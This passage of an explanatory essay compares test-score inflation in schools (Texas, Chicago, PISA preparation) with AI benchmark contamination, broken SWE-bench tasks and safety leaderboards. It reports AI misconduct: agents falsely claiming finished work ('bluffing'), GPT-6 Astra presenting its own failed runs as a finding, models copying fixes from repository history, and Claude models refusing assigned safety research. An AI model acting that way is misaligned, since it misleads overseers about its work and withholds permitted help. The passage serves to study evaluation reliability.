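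### Two stories about Texas

Later studies used publicly identified tests. In the 1990s, scores on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the test to graduate, and scores affected how the state evaluated teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on NAEP, expressing both in standard deviations because the two tests have different scales.

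Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.13 standard deviations in reading on NAEP, the national test, and 0.31 on TAAS, the state test. On a scale like PISA's, those gains would be 13 and 31 points. Black and Hispanic students together gained 0.15 on NAEP, while the largest gain for any group on TAAS was 0.49. The gap between black and white students grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 the gap on TAAS was about half as large as the gap on NAEP.

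Some of the progress was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas students gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP, well above the national trend, although they gained even more on TAAS. The mathematics comparison covers overlapping but not identical years. An earlier RAND study had praised the state's NAEP results. The second RAND study came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the Texas governor was a candidate, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two as seemingly contradictory. They can both be right, since Texas could have done better than similar states while its TAAS gains overstated how fast it was improving.

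Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students took TAAS. The table shows some of the correlations, first between individual students' scores and then between school averages.

| Pair of tests | Students | Schools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended mathematics and hands-on science (neither used by the state) | 0.53 | 0.71 |
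| TAAS mathematics and open-ended mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Correlations between tests normally get stronger when researchers compare school averages instead of individual students' scores, because students' luck averages out. But the correlation between the two mathematics tests almost vanished at the school level, while a school's average on TAAS mathematics predicted its TAAS reading average very well. One possible reason is that differences in how hard schools prepared for TAAS affected the averages more than differences in mathematics skill did. The researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools that did not represent the state.

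### What Chicago's students got better at

A change in average scores doesn't show which skills improved. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) examines results on individual test items in Chicago. In 1996 the city began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading. Students in third, sixth and eighth grade also needed a minimum score to advance to the next grade, and in the first year about 20% of third-graders had to repeat the grade.

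Scores on the city's test rose sharply, more than earlier trends would have predicted and more than in other large Midwestern cities. There was no comparable jump on the low-stakes Illinois state test. In mathematics, students improved most on computation and number concepts, which the city's test emphasized. They improved little, if at all, on estimation, interpreting data and multi-step problems. Part of the overall gain also came from students trying harder.

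This pattern looks like reallocation, so whether it was an improvement depends on which skills matter. Someone who thinks Chicago's children badly needed to learn arithmetic could call the policy a success, but a parent who took the score to measure mathematics in general would have been misled.

After the stakes rose, Chicago's schools also placed more students in special education, which exempted many of them from the test or kept their scores out of the reports. There is no evidence that incentives caused Catalonia's exemptions.

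### Is cheating a better explanation?

Phelps, a critic of this research, argues that lax security and cheating cause score inflation, not high stakes. His main example is a 1980s scandal in which every American state that used nationally normed tests claimed to be above the national average. He points out that those tests had no stakes.

The answer depends partly on what counts as stakes. Koretz told Tes, a British education magazine, that stakes don't require formal rewards or penalties, and that it is enough for teachers to believe that scores are what matters for them. The 1991 district had none of the penalties that came later, but its teachers felt strong pressure.

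Cheating may be part of the explanation in Texas, where teachers gave the state test to their own students, but it explains less elsewhere. Leaked items or altered answer sheets should have made the 1991 district's official scores differ from its scores on the parallel form, but they hardly did. In Chicago, Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt found that classroom cheating increased substantially after 1996, but estimated that it accounted for only a very small part of the gains. Better security is worth having, but it won't stop teachers from skipping topics that never appear on the test.

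The evidence is also mixed on whose scores are inflated most. In Education Next's *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, Koretz says that the limited research suggests more inflation among disadvantaged students, which would fit the shrinking racial gap on TAAS. In the 1991 district, however, the drop in scores on the old test was almost unrelated to a school's share of minority or poor students.

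### How countries prepare for PISA

Students don't need a good PISA score to graduate and don't receive individual marks, so the pressure falls on ministers. According to BusinessWorld, the Philippine education secretary, Sonny Angara, recalled that people were angry in 2022 because the country had not prepared. Explained PH's *DepEd gears up for PISA 2025 via special science program* (2024) describes the ministry's plan to bring PISA-like questions into science lessons for a target of 1.6 million students. Officials in the Manila region wrote such questions themselves and urged teachers to use them in daily lessons, according to Philippine News Agency's *DepEd*.

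Other countries have done similar things on a smaller scale. At a two-day seminar in Tashkent, Uzbek education specialists studied PISA's methods and an online platform of PISA-format questions (Gazeta.uz, April 2024). Bulgaria's ministry linked to online sample tests ten days before the country's testing period began, according to BNR's *Students will now be able to test their PISA skills online* (2025).

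Some of this coaching is useful. Angara said that officials taught students to use laptops "because in 2022 they did not know how to use them", and that students had been rattled and failed to finish. If so, the 2022 score understated what students knew, and laptop lessons that raised the next score would make it more accurate. But the trend between the two rounds would then look better than the actual change in students' science or reading.

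Preparation that reaches only the students in the sample is harder to defend. In February 2015, Malaysia's education ministry announced that students taking that year's test had received PISA-style exercises and that their teachers had been trained by the ministry, according to The Star's *Students being prepped for Pisa assessment* (2015). The sample was 9,660 students in 230 schools. If other schools did not get the same help, the sample no longer represented the country.

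*DepEd taps experts for better Pisa scores* reports that about 7,000 of 1.9 million students in the Philippines would take the test, so each would represent about 270. If only those 7,000 got extra lessons, and their scores rose by 10 points, the reported national mean would also rise by 10 points, but the average gain across all 1.9 million students would be 0.04. The tested students might really have learned something, and an audit test given to them would confirm it. Only testing students outside the sample would reveal that the others had not improved.

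### How much does practice help?

Avvisati and Borgonovi (2020), in *Learning Mathematics Problem Solving through Test Practice*, used PISA's random assignment of test items to measure the effect of practice. In 2012, students in 32 countries first took a two-hour paper test with 30, 60 or 90 minutes of mathematics, and science and reading items filled the rest. Most took a second test on a computer later that day. Among the 19,355 students whose second test was in mathematics, those who had worked on more mathematics items earlier did slightly better. The amount of earlier mathematics made no difference for another 19,481 students, whose second test was in general problem solving.

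The students had therefore improved at more than managing their time or reasoning in general. It's less clear that they had become better at mathematics, because the same experts had written both mathematics tests to the same framework. The practice was also weak, because nobody told the students which answers were right. The experiment doesn't measure the benefit of seeing PISA items for the first time, since every student had at least half an hour of mathematics and two hours of PISA altogether.

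*Coaching for the PISA test* (2007) reports a German experiment that came closer to what ministries do. It tested whether coaching, a practice test, or both could raise reading and mathematics scores. Only the combination had substantial effects. So a country is unlikely to gain much by posting a few sample tasks online, but it might by giving students a practice test and then coaching them.

PISA is still harder to prepare for than the Texas test was. Texas published its items after each round and wrote very similar ones for the next. The OECD keeps many PISA items secret so it can reuse them. Angara complained about this secrecy when he compared PISA with the bar exam. PISA also spreads a large pool of items over many students, so a teacher can't concentrate on the few dozen that one student will see.

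### The case for teaching to a good test

Teaching to the test is only a problem if the test leaves out something important. If an exam asks students to write a clear essay on a topic they have never seen, the best preparation is probably to write a lot of essays. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* describes early studies in which teachers who were judged on simple skills stopped making time for harder ones. That is a reason to give tests harder and more varied tasks. PISA's items ask students to apply what they know to unfamiliar situations, so its supporters can fairly say they are worth practising. The economist Eric Hanushek has suggested a bank of questions so large that schools could see them all in advance, because learning to answer them would amount to learning the subject.

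But better tasks alone did not prevent score inflation in Kentucky. Its test followed a respected national framework and consisted mainly of written answers and practical tasks, which reformers usually recommend. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* that matching a test to what schools should teach is not enough, and recommends attainable targets, several measures and more professional judgement. Even a good test only samples a subject, and if its tasks take the same form each year, teachers can learn that form. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), part of a standard handbook for test specialists, warns that evidence of a test's validity under low stakes does not justify using it to hold schools accountable.

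Another complaint is that tests narrow what schools teach. PISA ranks countries in science, reading and mathematics, so a minister who wants a higher rank has a reason to take time from history or music. Avvisati and Borgonovi, who both worked at the OECD, acknowledge this criticism of school tests in general. They answer that the effect depends on the test and how schools use it, and cite research in which some tests narrowed the curriculum while others broadened it or encouraged students to work together.

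This kind of narrowing can do harm without inflating any score. If a school drops music for extra mathematics, its students may become better at mathematics, and an audit test in mathematics would confirm the gain. In Chicago, scores in science and social studies rose more slowly than those in reading and mathematics after 1996. Jacob could see this only because students also took tests in science and social studies.

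## How do AI models come to be trained for their tests?

A teacher who wants higher scores has to decide which lessons to change. AI developers make similar decisions about training data, but a model can also learn a test's answers by accident. Developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages and code, and researchers publish many benchmarks online. Researchers call it contamination when a benchmark's tasks or answers end up in the training data.

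### Four ways to prepare a model

Contamination gets the most attention, but a developer can also raise a score without the model ever seeing a test item.

| Route | How it happens | Closest school counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in the training data (contamination) | The data include the tasks or their solutions | A leaked exam paper |
| Early access to test material | A developer sees the tasks before its rivals do | A school that gets the paper early |
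| Practice on similar tasks | A developer trains the model on tasks of the same kind or in the same format | Coaching, or ordinary teaching |
| Repeated tuning against a known score | A developer tries many versions of a model, scores each on the benchmark and keeps the best | Lessons adjusted after every mock exam, if the real exam repeats the mock's questions |

Early access to a benchmark's questions inflates a developer's score only if the developer uses it, and outsiders can rarely check whether that happened. This was the worry about FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for and could partly see.

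Developers often try to filter test items out of their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compares 1,535 training tasks for command-line work with 3,251 test tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Looking only for shared passages would not be enough. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit shortcuts, cites research in which paraphrased test items got past text-matching filters, and other research in which models learned a benchmark's content from datasets derived from it.

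Even a perfect filter would not remove practice on similar tasks. The benchmarks in that check include three versions of Terminal-Bench, and the training tasks are meant to make models better at the same sort of work.

Whether such practice builds a skill depends on how close it is to the test. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents learn from experience with business tasks, gives an agent five training tasks and then five test tasks in the same invented company. If the training tasks showed the exact procedure needed for the test, the agent might score higher just by reusing a template, like the New York students who could pick the largest number without understanding exponents. *GDPevo* therefore spreads the company's rules across the training tasks and combines them differently in the test.

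Repeated tuning can inflate a score even if no test item is in the training data, just as choosing the best of several private variants can inflate a score on Arena. Suppose a developer compares 20 equally good versions of a model on a 500-task benchmark, and each version can solve about 80% of such tasks. The standard error of each score is 1.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 3 points too high on average. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so the real excess is probably smaller.

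Tuning also changes the model itself. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that Google and Meta chose the mix of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by comparing the benchmark scores of models trained on different mixes. This is a reasonable way to look for good data, but it favours data that help with whatever is in the benchmarks.

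### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was prone to contamination because its answers were on the web before the benchmark existed. It draws on public software projects whose maintainers had already fixed the bugs. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and discarded the faulty ones.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports two investigations into the slowdown.

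OpenAI first audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5%).** These reject correct solutions because of a detail that the task never mentioned. In one case, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", and a fix that works perfectly under another name fails.
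- **Tests that are too wide (18.8%).** These check for work that the task did not ask for. One problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%, and the unaudited problems may include more. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If all 82 were impossible to solve, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record.

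The second investigation looked for contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, over 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one task and its fix when given only the task's identification number.

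This proves that the models had been trained on some of the material, but not how much. OpenAI published a few examples but did not report how many problems each model had memorized. GPT-5 was also given the answers, so it could have revealed them, although OpenAI used another model to check for this. Even if a model can recite a fix when asked, it may not use that fix while working on the code.

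Some evidence suggests that memory helped GPT-5.2. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One requires a setting called "edit_only" that isn't in the task's instructions, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the project added this setting at about that time. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record had risen in six months. But OpenAI describes the model's reasoning for only one of them, and the model may have solved others by guessing well.

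OpenAI compared the situation to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

### Why broken tasks reward memory

A test that is too narrow normally understates a model's ability, because it marks correct solutions as wrong. Contamination matters less on a fair task, since a strong model would often have solved it anyway. The two problems are worse together, because when a task can't be solved from its description, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage over one that hasn't.

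Let $f$ be the share of flawed tasks, $a$ the share of sound tasks that a model solves, and $m$ the share of flawed tasks that it passes through memory or luck. Its score is

$$(1-f)\,a + f\,m$$

Suppose 30% of the tasks are flawed. One model solves 90% of the sound tasks and passes 10% of the flawed ones, for a score of 66%. Another solves 80% of the sound tasks and passes half of the flawed ones, for a score of 71%, so it ranks higher even though it is worse at programming. As models improve, they all approach 100% on the sound tasks, and the flawed ones account for more of the difference between their scores.

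An exam with a mistake in its answer key would have the same effect. A student who works out the right answer loses the mark, while one who has seen the key gets it.

### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's investigation had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026.

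OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed these and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither count includes flaws that the filter missed. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who audited the whole benchmark, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks whose tests are so lax that an incomplete fix can pass.

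Lax tests raise scores even without memorization, but they can't explain all of the 80.3%. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks were sound, and lax tests were the main problem in another 9.4%. A model that passed all of these would score 75.3%, so at least 5 points, or about 37 tasks, must have come from tasks with some other flaw, such as a requirement missing from the description. By the agents' lower counts, the minimum is 3.6 points, or about 26 tasks.

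Some of these successes may be good guesses, since programmers name things fairly predictably. Others may come from looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the software projects' stored history. This is more like finding the answer key in the exam room than preparing for the exam. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the part of the history that contains the human solution.

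Much of the rise was still real. Even if the best early model had failed every broken task and the best later one had passed them all, those tasks would account for only 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 must have come from tasks in which the engineers found no serious flaw, although contamination could have raised scores on those tasks too.

Developers knew about the risk before July. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, attached a note about memorization to the SWE-bench Pro score, and that Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies reported the scores anyway. He also objects that OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, outsiders could rescore the models on only the sound tasks and see whether the ranking changes.

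### New questions in the old style

Another way to look for inflation is to write an audit test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a then widely used benchmark of school mathematics problems. They had people write a new set, GSM1k, in the same style and at the same level of difficulty. To check the match, they showed annotators four old problems and one new one and asked which was new. The annotators were right in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and the difference could easily be chance.

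Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse on them at almost every size. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to generate GSM8K's problems tended to lose more, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that memorization caused part of the drop but not all of it. They also stress that even the worst-affected models could solve many problems they had never seen.

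GSM1k resembles the parallel form that Koretz and colleagues used in the American district. Students did well on that form but struggled when the same content came in other formats. Similarly, GSM1k can show that a model has memorized the old problems, but not that its developer has trained it heavily on short word problems of this type.

Researchers can also look for contamination within a single benchmark. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the tasks most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorization is probably only part of the reason, because tasks that resemble a lot of public code may also be easier.

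Companies now also build tests from code that has never been public. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from businesses and set tasks such as calculating taxes and migrating customers. The best result, from Claude Fable 5.1, was 38.8%. The difference between this and a score on a public benchmark does not show how much the public score is inflated, because the private tasks are of a different kind and may be harder. With only ten tasks, the margin of error could also be as large as 30 points either way.

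### Practice without the answers

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call practice on similar tasks "training on the test task" and studied its effect. They don't consider it malpractice. Developers want models that can answer questions, so it makes sense to train them on questions and answers. But if some developers do more of this than others, a comparison of their models partly measures how much practice each one had.

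They tested 56 base models, meaning models that have had only their first, general round of training. They divided them into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to mention exam-like material in their descriptions of training data. Newer models often use more computing power as well, so the researchers separated the two effects with the formula

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

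Here $A$ is the model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in training, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones trained with the same computing power.

The researchers then gave all the models the same extra training and tested them again. The training used about 100,000 questions from other tests for the multiple-choice benchmarks and about 600,000 practice problems for mathematics.

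| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, in percentage points | Difference after equal preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school-level questions), as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense), as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining differences is statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the extra training, as one would expect if the newer ones had already received similar training.

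ARC and HellaSwag also help to rule out contamination as the main explanation. Their usual format doesn't list the options, and the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but they pulled ahead when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. MMLU normally lists the options, and the newer models' lead almost vanished when the researchers removed them. If the newer models had memorized the questions, they should have kept some lead in both formats. Much of their lead came from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than greater knowledge.

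The researchers also created the effect on purpose. They trained copies of older models on the practice material, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups received further training of the same kind, the difference was 0.6 points.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" proposes giving every model the same preparation before the test. The paper compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and eventually everyone did it. The equivalent for PISA would be to give every student in the sample the same practice session first. Filipino students who had never used a laptop would then lose fewer points because of their inexperience with one.

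Giving models equal preparation for a test can change their ranking. The Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models before the extra training, but no family was ahead afterwards. The apparent progress since November 2023 for a given amount of computing power also shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

Outsiders can use this method only if a model's developer lets them retrain it, and the developers of the strongest models mostly keep them closed. It's also unclear what practice material would be right for a benchmark of long office or programming tasks, for which a developer might have spent months building its own material.

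A more basic objection is that equal preparation measures what a model could do after more training, whereas most people use a model without training it further. For them, a model that is already good at answering questions really is better. The case for equal preparation is strongest for base models, which developers nearly always train further before release. The researchers also got similar results for 36 finished chat and instruction-following models. All of these models are now old, and the effect could be larger or smaller in current ones.

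### Two models that tie on an index but not at work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is much harder to practise for. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which models did jobs such as planning research and designing graphics. Epoch scored the output against a list of what it expects from employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these expectations on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

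Epoch published another round in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

One possible reason is that Astra's benchmark scores are inflated. Hong and colleagues say that developers sometimes train models for benchmarks, and compare this to teaching high-school students to the SAT, an American university entrance exam. But inflation would mean that Astra is worse at mathematics or programming than its scores suggest. Much of Epoch's work requires other skills, such as judging what makes a chart clear or which result matters most. Two students can have equal and accurate marks in mathematics while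 one writes much better essays.

The previous versions of the two models already had different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the overall index and Fable 5.1 164. Fable scored higher in software engineering, 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. An index with more writing and design, or less mathematics, might have put the two models further apart.

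A different selection of tasks can also favour Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, even though the paper calls it bad at software engineering.

The number of tasks also matters. The October round had only 11 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If a later round is about as small, failing badly on two or three tasks could account for most of a 17-point gap. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing an easy task lowers the average score, whereas excusing weak students from a test raises a school's average.

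To find out whether Astra's scores are inflated, someone would have to give Astra and Fable new problems of the same kinds as those in the index. If Astra lost many more points than Fable, inflation would be a better explanation than narrow coverage.

### Rankings that survive a new test

Scores can be too high while the order of the models is still right. If preparation adds 10 points to every model's score, their order doesn't change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) allows a partial check of this because it reports six models' scores on both the old and new versions of the company's programming benchmark.

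| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Of the 15 pairs of models, 12 are in the same order on both versions. The other three all involve SWE-2, which fell from third place to last. It may have fallen because its developer had prepared it for the old version, or because it is weak at large changes to software. The new version has bigger tasks and stricter grading, so lower scores alone are not evidence that any model's old score was inflated.

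Results on the private code in Real-SWE give a little more support. Fable 5.1 came first and GPT-6 Astra second, the same order as in Epoch's software engineering scores, but ten tasks are too few to settle such a close comparison.

Rankings are most likely to be accurate when the models date from the same period and their developers prepare them in similar ways. The older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested had received less training for the tests than the newer ones, so the comparison over time was misleading. Score inflation in schools can likewise distort a district's trend even if its top-ranked school really is the best.

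A company that just wants to know which model to buy needs only a correct ranking. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified and reorganizes a team on the assumption that the model can handle incoming bug reports. The director needs more than a ranking, because that decision depends on the score itself and on how closely the team's bugs resemble the ones in the benchmark.

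## What changes when a leaderboard ranks safety?

An engineering director who lets a model handle bug reports also needs to know how it behaves when a task goes wrong. It might delete files it wasn't asked to touch, or report a repair it never made. Safety leaderboards rank models on this kind of behavior. As with any leaderboard, operators can leave out tasks and developers can prepare models for the test. Ranking safety adds two problems, because good behavior is harder to define than a correct answer, and a model that behaves well in a test may not do so elsewhere.

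### What counts as safe?

Refusals are the simplest thing to score. A tester sends harmful requests and counts how many the model turns down. A model that refused everything would get full marks but be useless, so some leaderboards also penalize needless refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public benchmarks with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them.

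A refusal in words is not enough for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Arena published its first ranking of agent safety on 3 December 2026. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, explains that Arena picked 735 harmful requests involving hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Fifteen open-weight models received each request five times in a sandbox with no internet access, and other AI models judged whether the tested models had helped.

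On average, the models went along with the request in about 15% of runs. In 29.5% of cases, a model took an action before refusing. A test that scored only the final answer would have missed those actions.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to do the research. A leaderboard that ranked models on avoiding sabotage would give those two full marks, even though a lab that needed the research done might rank them last.

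### Thirty-seven behaviours in 904 conversations

Some benchmarks cover much more than refusals. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. Both work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies.

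Each of their 904 scenarios is a staged conversation in which behaving well has a downside. In one, a user presents a business plan with bad numbers and then mentions having been through a start-up accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism instead of deferring to the user's credentials. Some scenarios escalate only if the model shows signs of giving way. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, marks every conversation from 1 to 5, and 4 or more is a pass.

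Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90.0% of the scenarios and Claude 4.5 Opus 89.9%, a difference of about one scenario. GPT-5.2 came third with 87.1%, and Mistral Large 3 came last with 42.8%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

The overall score depends on how many scenarios each category has. Non-manipulation has 239 and robustness only 75, or 8% of the total. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three, so a benchmark with more attacks would have given the leaders lower scores.

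Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations, including its own, and came second. Petrova and Burden checked its scores by having five people rate each of 50 conversations. The human and AI scores had a correlation of 0.84 and were within one point of each other in 84% of cases. There was less agreement about which bad behaviours had occurred, at only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prolific gives this figure as 0.33 on its live leaderboard and says failures were too rare for a good comparison. A separate analysis found negligible favouritism towards Claude models.

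### Does good behaviour come as a package?

Petrova and Burden found that models which did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive. The best weighted combination of the 37 scores captured 60.2% of the variation between models, and the next best captured only 7.8%. They compare this general factor to *g*, which intelligence researchers use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

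If the factor is real, a leaderboard could test a few behaviours and predict the rest. But the same pattern could appear without a single underlying trait. Companies that invest heavily in safety training probably work on many behaviours at once, and the 24 models came from only nine companies. One judge marked everything, so a bias towards some models' style would also raise their scores on every behaviour.

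Self-preservation was the one behaviour that did not fit the general factor, with a loading of −0.11. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that well-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves. On their scale, though, a high score should mean good behaviour, so a negative loading would suggest that well-behaved models are more inclined to preserve themselves. With only 24 models, −0.11 is too close to zero to support either reading.

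### Scoring agents on real work

Arena's Alignment Index, which appeared in October 2026, scores agents as they do real work for users. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says the index checks for actions the user did not ask for, statements or facts attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. The first version covered more than 90,000 sessions and 27 models. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

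Arena lists the index among its agent rankings, which depend on random assignment. If users chose their own models, people with long and risky jobs might choose the strongest one, which would then have more chances to do damage. Arena instead assigns a model at random to each session, as in a medical trial. For an outcome $Y$ and $K$ models, the effect of model $m$ is

$$\tau_m = E[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E[Y \mid k]$$

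In the Alignment Index, $Y$ could be 1 if the agent falsely claims to have finished and 0 otherwise. If one model does this in 4% of its sessions and the average across all models is 7%, its effect is a reduction of 3 percentage points. Arena's published method applies this calculation to five signals of performance, such as users' approval and recovery from failed commands, and gives recent sessions more weight. The Alignment Index probably uses the same design to measure different outcomes.

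Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but failures still have to be noticed to be counted. Arena describes agents that presented a job as complete when they could have admitted leaving part of it undone, and calls this "bluffing". If neither the user nor the scoring software notices the bluff, it counts as a success.

Even a perfect detector of false claims could produce a misleading ranking, because an agent that completes its task has no failure to conceal. Suppose model A fails 40% of its tasks and conceals 10% of those failures, while model B fails 10% and conceals 30%. False claims then appear in 4% of A's sessions and 3% of B's. B ranks as more honest, although it is three times as likely to conceal a given failure. A leaderboard could correct this by also publishing the rate of false claims among failed tasks.

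### Is it safety or just ability?

The example is a small case of what Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called "safetywashing". A more capable model can score higher on a safety benchmark without behaving any better, and its developer can then present the higher score as progress on safety.

"Safetywashing" proposes a way to check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability. The method combines each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and then correlates that score with results on each safety benchmark. Many of the correlations were strong, including the one for TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to draw out false answers. A model that knows more facts will get more of these questions right, whether or not it is more honest. But more capable models tended to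 do worse on MACHIAVELLI, a test of power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games.

By this test, *Pressure Reveals Character* partly measures capability. Its general factor correlates at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which accounts for about half the variation in the factor. Only 19 models had both scores, so the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.4 and 0.9.

Later benchmarks are designed to separate the two. MASK, from a group led by Ren, first records what a model believes when nothing is at stake, then tests whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. A model that knows little can therefore still count as honest. Petrova and Burden cite MASK's finding that honesty does not correlate with general capability.

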